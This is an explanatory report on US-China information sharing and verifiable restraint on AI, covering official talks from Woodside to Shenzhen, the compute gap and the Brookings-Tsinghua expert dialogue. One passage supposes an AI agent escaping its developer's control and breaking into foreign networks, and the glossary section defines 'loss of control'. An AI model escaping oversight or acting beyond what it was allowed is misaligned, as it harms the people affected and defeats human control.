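# Information sharing and verifiable restraint on AI between the United States and China

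## What would it mean for the US and China to share information or show restraint on AI?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and their governments have discussed its dangers on and off since 2023. Two proposals recur in those talks and in writing about them. Sharing information would mean that each country tells the other more about its advanced AI, such as its accidents or testing methods. Showing restraint would mean that each holds back from something it could otherwise do and lets the other verify that it has. Restraint matters most to people who believe the two countries are racing to build AI as capable as humans and doubt that either would slow down alone. AI returned to the official agenda in 2026, when Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen.

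### AGI, frontier models and compute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly everything. Neither term has an agreed test, so two governments could promise not to build AGI and later disagree about whether one of them had. The terms became less clear in September 2026, when the White House began to use "super intelligence" for AI in general. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), Trump wrote before receiving Xi in Washington that "super intelligence", meaning AI as a whole, would be a big topic and that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is".

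A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies in both countries build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. A government that wants to describe its country's frontier AI to a rival, or restrain it, therefore depends on private firms for information and compliance. The firms also differ in how much they already disclose. Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone, including American researchers, can download, run and examine internally. Most of the top American models are closed, so Chinese researchers can mostly only query them through the company's own service.

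Compute is the computing power that companies use to train or run AI. Analysts measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. Because chips vary in performance, analysts often convert the total into "H100-equivalents", after a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Training a frontier model took a handful of processors a decade ago and now takes tens of thousands of AI chips, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). That many chips fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity, so outsiders can count compute more easily than ideas or software, and many proposals for limits on AI start from it.

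### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

On publicly available models, China is about three months behind. For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day a public closed model reached the same score on a single index of AI ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, was at 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, or 52 days if measured on 23 October, when Moonshot first offered the model through its paid service.

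Other measures show different gaps. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, cited a different index on which the model scored 55 at its launch, ahead of Fable 5.1 and two other leading American models and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. Epoch AI, an AI research institute, found in older data that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026 the Brookings Institution scholar Kyle Chan told a US House committee that the lag was still "several months or more" (Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). The gap may have narrowed since then, though part of the difference could come from the tests that make up each index. All of these comparisons leave out unreleased models, the kind a rival government would most want to hear about. Raschka notes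 that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

The difference in chips is much larger. The Ascend 950, the 2026 flagship of China's leading AI chip designer, Huawei, has about half the computing power of Nvidia's 2022 H100 and a seventh of that of Nvidia's current B300. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to make 1.5 million chips this year and Nvidia roughly six million, which would leave Huawei with about 25 times less total computing power. China also buys foreign chips, so the gap between the two countries is smaller than the gap between the two companies. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute that entered use since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Using the same data, the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new compute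 rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, and that China holds about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. China's share of computing power is lower than its share of chips because its chips are weaker on average.

Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If American capacity grew at that pace, it passed China's present level about 20 months ago. Chinese companies are therefore much closer to American ones in models than in computing hardware. Chan attributes this to more efficient model designs, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad, and distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. How much each contributes is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of compute into China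 by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's total compute at the time.

Much of the chip gap results from US export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. According to Roytburg, loosening the controls was among Xi's main requests in September. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two presidents left the dispute unresolved when they met again in November. The controls also make Chinese intentions harder to judge. Restraint means holding back from AI development or use that a country could otherwise pursue, so a Chinese company that trains a smaller model because it cannot get the chips or the money is not showing restraint. An American official cannot conclude from the smaller model that Beijing has decided against a race.

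### Telling, agreeing, keeping and proving

"Cooperation on AI" can mean sharing information with the other side, agreeing on a limit, keeping to that limit, or proving that one has kept to it. These acts require very different things of a government.

The United States and China could share information without promising anything about what they will build. If an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, escaped an American company's control and started breaking into Chinese networks, Washington could warn Beijing that the intrusion was an accident. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned in May 2026 that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter survey of Chinese expert opinion. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had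 proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents relevant to national security. The governments could also exchange knowledge when there is no incident to report. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University gives as examples methods for evaluating models, techniques for detecting deepfakes, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Cai wants the exchange to be mutual and says China would not join a framework that the United States had defined alone.

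In an agreement on a limit, both sides name something they will refrain from doing. The two countries have made one such agreement that touches AI. In Lima in November 2024, their presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested another to the UN Security Council in September 2026, a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Both examples restrict a use of AI. An agreement could also limit its development, for instance by capping the compute that anyone may use to train a single model.

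A country that has accepted a limit still has to keep to it. In the nuclear case, this means that the armed forces go on leaving the launch decision to people, even if a general comes to believe that software would decide faster. Restraint does not require an agreement. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the same Security Council meeting that the company had slowed its own AI development before and would do so again. A government could do the same without consulting anyone.

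One country may exercise restraint without the other being able to see it. If both countries accepted a ceiling on training compute and China observed it strictly, American officials would still not know this unless Beijing gave them something to check, such as records from the chips in its data centers. Checking compliance against evidence, rather than relying on a promise, is called verification. The Lima statement would be hard to verify because the evidence lies in the command systems that each country guards most closely. A costly signal is weaker than verification but better than a bare assurance. It is an act that a country would be unlikely to take if its stated intention were false. Cancelling a large data center after paying for most of it might count.

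A limit also has to be precise before anyone can prove compliance with it. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said in Shenzhen that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Few people would object to that, but no inspector could test it because it specifies neither a forbidden act nor a quantity to measure. Incident warnings avoid this problem because they don't require a limit. Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, then building ways for governments to verify one another's commitments, and then adding a global alert system. Bessent's proposal starts with the alerts. That order is probably easier for two governments that distrust each other, though an alert system alone would not restrict what either could build.

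### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify talks between rival countries by who takes part. Track one means official talks between governments, whose participants speak for their state. Track two means unofficial talks between experts, former officials, scientists or company staff, so any agreement they announce is between the participants and binds no government. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and non-officials. The officials usually take part in a private capacity, so a serving diplomat can try out an idea without making it national policy. The categories are a little less clear-cut for China, because many of its experts work for state institutions. For example, Zhao Hai, who called at Davos in January 2026 for the two governments to revive their track-one dialogue on AI, belongs to the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state body, but was not speaking as a negotiator.

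Talks on any track may produce confidence-building measures, which are limited steps, such as notifications or hotlines, that lower the risk of misreading the other side. Only governments can put most of them into effect. Washington and Moscow, for example, set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had exposed how slowly messages passed between them. The line gave each leadership a quick way to explain itself, though it did not remove any missiles. Similar measures for AI would include an incident channel, a standing line through which one government warns the other of a serious AI event, and the joint or parallel exercises on AI-related risks that Xiao recommends. Because such steps require little of either side, rivals can take them while the rivalry continues, but the steps also reveal little about whether either side is holding back.

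### Timeline of official contacts

- 15 November 2023, Woodside, California: Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agree to open government talks on AI.
- 14 May 2024, Geneva: officials from the two governments meet for those talks.
- 16 November 2024, Lima: Biden and Xi affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- 13–15 May 2026, Beijing: Trump and Xi agree to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.
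- 24 September 2026, Washington: Trump receives Xi, and China announces that the new dialogue has met for the first time.
- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen: Xi calls on both countries to coordinate more closely against AI safety risks.

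## What did the government talks of 2023 and 2024 achieve?

Under President Biden, American and Chinese officials met once to discuss AI, and the two presidents made one shared statement about nuclear weapons. The governments did not agree to any limit on AI development or set up a regular way to tell each other about it. The public record of the talks consists mostly of readouts, the summaries that each government writes and publishes separately after a meeting, so a point that appears in only one readout may be something the other side heard but did not accept.

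### The promise at Woodside

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at Filoli, a country estate in Woodside, California. They agreed to restart military communication, cooperate against the fentanyl trade, and begin government talks on AI. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, in which the leaders affirmed the need to address "the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety through talks between the governments.

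The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists the AI talks among areas for "dialogue and cooperation", alongside a working group on narcotics. It does not mention advanced systems or safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the result "a modest deliverable" and noted that the Chinese wording was vaguer than the American. Beijing still publicized the agreement: Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) was a separate notice about the AI talks alone.

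American officials could read the Woodside promise as a plan to discuss dangerous AI systems, while Chinese officials could read it as a plan to discuss AI in general, including China's access to American technology. Xi told Biden at the summit that export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests". Biden said the United States would keep preventing others from using its advanced technologies against its security. The presidents did not announce a date, an agenda or the rank of the officials who would attend the talks, and their staffs still had to agree on the purpose.

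### The Geneva meeting

Six months passed before officials met. In February 2024, Seth Center, the State Department's deputy envoy for critical and emerging technology, said that the United States could discuss AI safety with China despite ongoing sanctions, according to Nextgov's *US has shared AI security interests with 'every country around the world'* (2024). Shortly before the meeting, the White House announced that the two governments would use it to exchange views on how each understood the risks of advanced AI and was trying to address them.

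American officials kept expectations low. One told reporters anonymously that the talks would lay the groundwork for later rounds rather than focus on "any particular deliverables", according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. The official would not say how likely a pledge on nuclear weapons was. American officials also ruled out technical collaboration, according to *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI.

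The meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House and the Chinese Foreign Ministry each published a readout, and together the readouts show who took part and what each side raised. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated the Chinese one.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of delegation | Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House, and Seth Center of the State Department | Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
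| Other bodies present | Department of Commerce | Ministry of Science and Technology; National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy; Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American restrictions on China in AI |
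| Position on international rules | Build global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Give the United Nations the leading role |

Neither government listed its defense ministry among the participants, although the anonymous American official had said the delegation would raise the Chinese military's growing use of AI.

The American complaint about misuse was vague. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, reported that the National Security Council's spokesperson did not say what kind of misuse she meant. She could have meant military AI, the surveillance of Chinese citizens, or deepfakes meant to mislead American voters, all of which worried people in Washington at the time. Chinese officials would have needed to know which one in order to respond, though the Americans may have been more specific in private.

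China's complaint was easier to interpret, although translations differed in tone. According to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), which the Chinese government posted on its English website, the delegation stated a "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression". Geopolitechs translated the same Chinese words as a "stern stance" on "restrictions and pressure". Beijing had already protested against American controls on advanced chips, and Biden had restricted American investment in Chinese AI. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that the Chinese delegation tried to get the technology limits reversed and proposed joint research projects. The American officials had come to discuss risk and had already ruled out such projects.

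The meeting ended without a joint statement, a concrete decision or a date for a second round. The two sides told each other how they viewed AI's risks and what measures they were taking, though much of this information was probably already public. Neither readout shows any sign that the officials discussed a particular model, test result or accident. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, nevertheless judged the meeting a useful precedent, since the two countries had never held such talks and their relations were tense.

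At the time, both governments seemed to expect another round. The Chinese Foreign Ministry called Geneva the "first meeting" of a dialogue. Three weeks later Nathaniel Fick, the American ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said in Washington that the United States was interested in continuing. He suggested that the governments could exchange information on how they were aligning frontier AI systems with human values. Such an exchange would have gone well beyond what either side reported from Geneva.

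### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The two governments supported each other more easily at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, with China among the co-sponsors. In July it adopted a Chinese-led resolution on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored. When Biden and Xi met again in November, the American readout listed the two co-sponsorships and the Geneva dialogue as progress.

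The resolutions placed few demands on either country. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, and the Assembly adopted the American one without a vote. Neither resolution required a government to report on its frontier models or to hold back from building one. Each country also had a diplomatic reason to co-sponsor the other's resolution, because both wanted the support of developing countries. China prefers to set AI rules at the UN, partly to keep the American government and companies from having decisive influence. According to China-US Focus, the United States put more of its effort into the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China. The two resolutions show that the governments could publicly agree on general aims for AI, even in a year when their officials could not agree on a joint statement in Geneva.

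### Why no second round followed

The United States and China never held a second meeting of the dialogue that began in Geneva. They agreed only in 2026 on a new one, which the Americans named the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The explanations for the gap come mostly from former officials and outside analysts, and none come from Chhabra, Center or Yang, who led the delegations.

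Ryan Hass, who worked on China policy in the Obama White House, blames poor preparation. In a Brookings Institution podcast about what the new dialogue could learn from the old one, he called the 2024 meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", and said that the two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the results (Hass and Edelman 2026, *From Geneva*). Both American readouts that mention the talks call them "candid and constructive". Diplomats use that phrase for many meetings, including unproductive ones, so it is weak evidence against Hass. But Hass had left government years before the meeting and did not explain how he knew what happened there.

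The record supports part of Hass's account, since the two sides did have different expectations. The Americans wanted to discuss technical risks, and the Chinese wanted relief from technology limits. Better preparation would have revealed this before the meeting, and the two sides might then have agreed on a narrower agenda, but China still would not have gotten what it wanted. Poor preparation therefore explains the bad first meeting better than it explains the lack of a second.

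A related explanation is that the delegations did not match. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and that the conversation drifted into politics and trade. The Asia Society, an American research and cultural organization, gives a different account in *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which says that generalists from diplomacy and the National Security Council staffed the channel and that the Geneva talks "sorely" lacked technical expertise.

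Neither account fully matches the lists of participants. A diplomat led the Chinese delegation, but it also included China's science, industry and internet agencies, which know more about AI than a foreign ministry does. The Americans Chhabra and Center held technology posts, but both posts were about policy. The lists name agencies, not the people they sent, so they don't show how much anyone in the room knew about testing AI models. MacCarthy and Schonander also describe the meeting as focused on military uses of AI, whereas both governments described a broader discussion of risk and governance. The two sides may have been poorly matched, but there is little evidence that only China lacked experts.

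Export controls were the clearest substantive dispute, and Chinese officials had reason to lose interest in a dialogue that would not address them. The United States was also considering new controls while the officials met. RSIS noted a Reuters report from that month that Washington might extend them from chips to advanced AI software. Yet the dispute did not prevent agreement at other times. Xi complained about the controls at Woodside and agreed to AI talks at the same meeting. He complained again in Lima in November 2024, where he and Biden made their nuclear statement. In 2026 the governments started a new dialogue with the controls still in place. The dispute probably made a second round less attractive to Beijing, but it cannot be the whole explanation.

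The change of government in Washington explains why nothing happened in 2025, but not why the talks stalled before then. RSIS warned a week after Geneva that a new Trump administration might suspend the AI talks, and the Asia Society reports that neither the channel nor Center's post at the State Department survived the transition. But Biden remained in office for eight months after Geneva, longer than it had taken to arrange that meeting. The election may have discouraged Chinese officials from putting effort into a channel that could soon close, though none of the accounts offers evidence that they reasoned this way.

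### Expertise without authority, and authority without expertise

The Asia Society's own explanation is that, in both governments, the officials who understand frontier models best have little power, while the officials with power cannot evaluate the models. It calls this the "expertise-authority gap". When two presidents endorse a dialogue, they create a channel, but somebody must then judge technical claims, agree on thresholds and order agencies or companies to act.

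Suppose American officials told their Chinese counterparts that a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and asked China to watch for the same ability in its own models. A diplomat in Beijing could pass the message on without being able to judge whether the test behind it was sound. A researcher at a Chinese laboratory who could judge the test would have no power to make other companies run it. Unless someone connected the two, the warning would have no effect. The same would be true of a Chinese warning to Washington.

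The largest group of US government specialists in testing frontier models works at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In 2024 it was called the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI voluntarily let CAISI test their advanced models, but it cannot stop a release. Its political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause the publication of its evaluations.

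Other agencies hold the authority. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, has far more influence, but it is an awkward partner for early talks with China because it is an intelligence service. The State Department has a bureau for arms control and strategic stability. Bessent leads the trade negotiations that produced the 2026 dialogue and has the president's confidence, but the Treasury has few staff for the subject and little experience with AI. An executive order of June 2026 brought some of these bodies together. It set up a classified process for testing the most capable models, chiefly for their ability to carry out cyberattacks, and encouraged but did not require companies to give the government up to 30 days of access before release.

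The problem in 2024 seems to have been partly the choice of American delegates. In April of that year, a month before the Geneva talks, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the American nuclear laboratories, which belong to the Department of Energy, began testing in a top-secret setting whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. It therefore seems to have lacked some of the government's most relevant expertise, perhaps because the work was new and secret.

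China divides responsibility for AI among its internet regulator, its industry, science and planning agencies, the Foreign Ministry, the security services and the armed forces. A network of research institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, provides technical knowledge. But according to the Asia Society, China still has no body with a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of frontier models. American testers would therefore have had no obvious counterpart in 2024 and would have trouble finding one now.

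The Asia Society regards distrust and strategic competition as fundamental, and uses the bureaucratic gap to explain why talks can fail even when leaders want them. The events of 2024 partly support this explanation. Within six months of Geneva, the two governments had agreed on a sentence about nuclear weapons, a subject on which presidents have clear authority and nobody needs to evaluate a model. The expert dialogue, which needed both authority and technical knowledge, did not meet again. But officials can schedule and hold a second meeting without specialists. The gap therefore explains the thin results in Geneva better than the failure to meet again, which probably had several causes.

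### The Lima statement

Biden met Xi for the last time as president in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders agreed on the need for "human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons. They also stressed that both countries should consider the risks of military AI and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that an official Chinese summary also included the nuclear point, which means both governments endorsed it publicly.

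Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the fullest first-hand account to reporters that day. He said that the two countries had made this statement for the first time (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). China seems to have changed its position more than the United States did. The United States had committed to human control in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official had publicly urged China to do the same. A reporter in Lima noted that China had recently declined to sign a document on the same subject at a conference in Seoul, and asked what had changed. Sullivan would not speak for Beijing, but said that the two countries had not had this agreement at Woodside and now did.

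The Lima statement applies only to the leader's decision to use nuclear weapons, which is one step in a longer process. Before that decision, satellites and radars scan for incoming missiles, officers judge whether a warning is real, and staff prepare options for the leader. Afterward, a communications network carries the order to the launch crews. Either country could use AI to detect an attack, estimate its size, choose targets or route orders without contradicting the statement.

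Those other steps can determine what the leader decides. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles in flight. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. Petrov had no power to launch weapons, so a rule about the decision to use nuclear weapons would not have required a human in his role. If software had replaced him and passed the alarm on as genuine, a human leader would still have made the decision, but with false information and only minutes to think. The American policy of 2022 is broader because it keeps a person involved in actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision, as well as in the decision itself.

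The term "human control" is also open to interpretation, because the presidents did not define it. A leader might approve a retaliatory strike in advance, on condition that certain sensors indicate an attack, and leave software to determine whether that condition has been met. One government could call this human control because a person set the rule, while another could call it an automatic launch. The presidents also set no limit on AI in conventional weapons, including those that could strike an enemy's nuclear forces. Experts have discussed some of these gaps unofficially.

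Neither country can verify the other's compliance with the statement as it stands. Satellite images can show a missile silo, but not the role that software plays in a command center. An inspector inside the center could confirm that people sit at the consoles, but not how far they rely on a machine's recommendation, and a software update could change the arrangement the next day. Neither government would welcome such an inspector, because knowing how a command system works would help the other side disable it. The statement came with no data exchange, no technical definitions and no follow-up meeting at which one side could question the other. China-US Focus had warned five months earlier that parallel statements by the two governments would be hard to verify or enforce.

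Sullivan argued that the statement still mattered. He told reporters he didn't believe there was "an imminent risk" of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI, but he saw a longer-term danger in two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. He also distinguished arms control, which concerns the number and location of weapons, from nuclear risk reduction, which aims to prevent mistakes and miscalculation. The Lima statement belongs to risk reduction, where a shared understanding can help before anyone can check it. China's growing arsenal makes this more pressing. RSIS cited an estimate of about 500 Chinese warheads in January 2024, up from 350 in 2021, compared with 3,708 in the American stockpile.

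MacCarthy and Schonander expect compliance even without inspections, partly because neither country made its policy depend on the other's. Each had its own reasons to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, and the negotiators settled only when and how to announce that policy. A leader who hands the launch decision to a machine gives up personal power and risks a catastrophic error, whatever the rival does. The statement may also help inside each government, since a general who proposed an automatic launch system would now have to contradict what the president said in public.

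For the same reason, the Lima statement is poor evidence of what the two governments would do if a rule on AI required one of them to give up an advantage. It does show that they can agree on a rule when their interests already coincide. As far as is known, neither president wanted what they both renounced, so the promise required no sacrifice and did not signal a willingness to make one. A limit on the development of AGI would be harder, because each country might expect to gain from breaking it while the other complied.

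When a reporter asked Sullivan whether Trump's incoming team had assured him that it would implement the statement, he answered, "No, obviously not." No definitions or checks followed, but in mid-2026 the Asia Society described the statement as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

### The Shenzhen understanding

A second understanding may now exist. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Bessent said on CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. "SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The difference in terms is unlikely to have caused confusion, because China's Foreign Ministry had said in September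 that it respected the American one, as 赵 reported in *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026).

Bessent's description was less consistent about the scope of the agreement. His first version covered "any military decisions". Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", but he did not define "major". These are very different rules. Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a person would react too slowly. The first version would seem to forbid that, and the second would allow it. The second would also allow an autonomous drone to choose its own targets once a commander had started the operation.

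On either reading, the Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima statement, which concerns only nuclear weapons. But its wording is weaker, because the presidents in Lima spoke of human "control", while Bessent spoke only of humans being "involved", which could describe someone who glances at a screen and approves every recommendation. The understanding would also be at least as hard to verify, since it would apply to far more weapons and command posts.

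China's readout does not confirm Bessent's account. In Xinhua's report of the meeting, Xi calls generally for keeping AI under human control but does not mention military decisions. The report also includes an agreement to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, and points on trade, narcotics, online fraud and Taiwan. China may have left out the military point because it regarded the exchange as informal, or because Xi's general phrase already covered it. Bessent may also have made a loose conversation sound like an agreement. The omission is harder to dismiss because Beijing published the nuclear point in 2024. Until both governments publish the same wording, the understanding is best treated as an American report of what Xi accepted.

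Bessent insisted that the agreement was separate from competition between the two countries. In the same interview, he argued that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips rented abroad. So if the two governments did accept a limit on military AI, they did so without slowing their competition over the technology. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the understanding in writing.

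### Ledger of results

| Subject | What the governments did | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government talks on AI (Woodside, 2023) | Both presidents agreed to hold them | Lapsed after one meeting; the governments agreed on a new dialogue in 2026 |
| AI risks and national rules (Geneva, 2024) | Officials exchanged views | No joint text |
| Chinese misuse of AI; American restrictions (Geneva, 2024) | Each side complained about the other | No settlement |
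| Two UN resolutions (2024) | Each country co-sponsored the other's | Adopted, but only as recommendations |
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Lima, 2024) | Both presidents affirmed it | No definitions or means of verification |
| Human involvement in major military action (Shenzhen, 2026) | Bessent reported an agreement | China's readout does not confirm it |

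## What have the unofficial dialogues produced?

American and Chinese experts began discussing AI unofficially before their governments did, and they kept meeting after the official talks lapsed. Their dialogues have produced two glossaries of AI terms, a series of crisis exercises, and joint statements by scientists on the dangers of advanced AI. One group agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, months before Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in Lima. Participants are proud that the experts agreed first, but there is little evidence that this led to the leaders' affirmation.

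Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, surveyed unofficial talks between China and Western countries in *The State of China-Western Track 1.5 and 2 Dialogues on AI*. Of eight AI dialogues held between 2022 and early 2024, only two focused on the safety of frontier AI, the most capable models.

### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The best-documented channel is between the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It grew out of a session on AI at a forum that Tsinghua hosted in July 2019, and the two teams first met that October. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid for the meetings, which took place in neutral countries. The teams met online during the pandemic.

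The CISS report *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, June 2026) counts 14 rounds of dialogue. That is about two a year, though the pace seems to have slowed. The twelfth round was in February 2025, so the teams met only twice in the next 16 months.

The participants are academics, think-tank researchers and former officials. Colin Kahl, who led the American team in 2024, had been the Pentagon's top policy official under Biden. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, says the Chinese side draws on a pool of about 20 to 30 experts. Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue while at Brookings, explained its original purpose in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a public discussion among participants. He and his colleagues feared that each country would build up military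 AI because it misread the other's plans, and that the two had almost no way to explain those plans to each other. The teams published nothing about the dialogue for the first few years, which Meserole thinks helped people speak freely.

In the early rounds, the teams exchanged memos before each meeting. Meserole thinks the most useful were about how AI systems fail. If American planners believe that China doesn't understand these failures, they will expect it to deploy unsafe systems quickly and be tempted to skimp on safety themselves. From the memos, each team learned that the other knew the dangers. He believes this helped participants answer people at home who wanted to rush military AI into service. If he is right, the exchange was a small case of shared information making restraint easier, but he gave no example of a program that anyone delayed as a result.

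The teams also worked through invented crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, began with short hypothetical cases and moved on to games in which Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The subjects included the accidental use of an AI-enabled weapon, disinformation, and the use of nuclear weapons. Schneider wrote the cases so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and she found that the differences between their proposals showed what each side feared most.

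By April 2024 the teams had agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, in particular the duties to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to keep harm proportionate. They also agreed that humans should oversee such weapons and must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Members of both teams have also written publicly about rules for military AI, as Sisson did in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. The teams agree less about AGI. Ryan Hass, who chaired the 2025 discussion, had the impression that Chinese participants were more skeptical that it would come soon, or at all, while Xiao said that Chinese scientists were divided.

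This work covers concepts and principles, not the weapons or models that either country has. Schneider said that nobody in the dialogue could speak for either military. She also noted that the United States had published policies on military AI, while the participants were still waiting for China to do the same.

### Two glossaries of AI terms

The American and Chinese experts wrote separate glossaries, often defining the same terms, though Kahl has described them as a "shared" glossary. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) draws on government publications where possible and warns that none of its definitions are official.

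The teams decided early on that they needed a glossary, because they kept using the same words to mean different things. They had an encouraging precedent in the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council published in 2022, after what Xiao described as ten years of difficult discussion. The AI teams avoided that kind of negotiation by not looking for common definitions. At their ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, they compared how their governments' agencies defined six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems". Both sides published their first entries that year. In February 2025 they proposed 20 more terms, on AI risks, and each side defined nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). They added "loss of control" in January 2026.

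The Chinese entries below come from two Tsinghua CISS publications, *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) and *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025).

| Term | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator | No single definition; "unacceptable" systems, which have five features, and "acceptable" ones, which stay under human control |
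| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and use a weapon that has been tested and that they have been trained to use | Not an official military term; understood as human confirmation at critical points, including before a strike |
| Loss of control | Humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system | An AI system does not follow the goals people intended, or people cannot oversee it and intervene; includes the spread of dangerous weapons knowledge |

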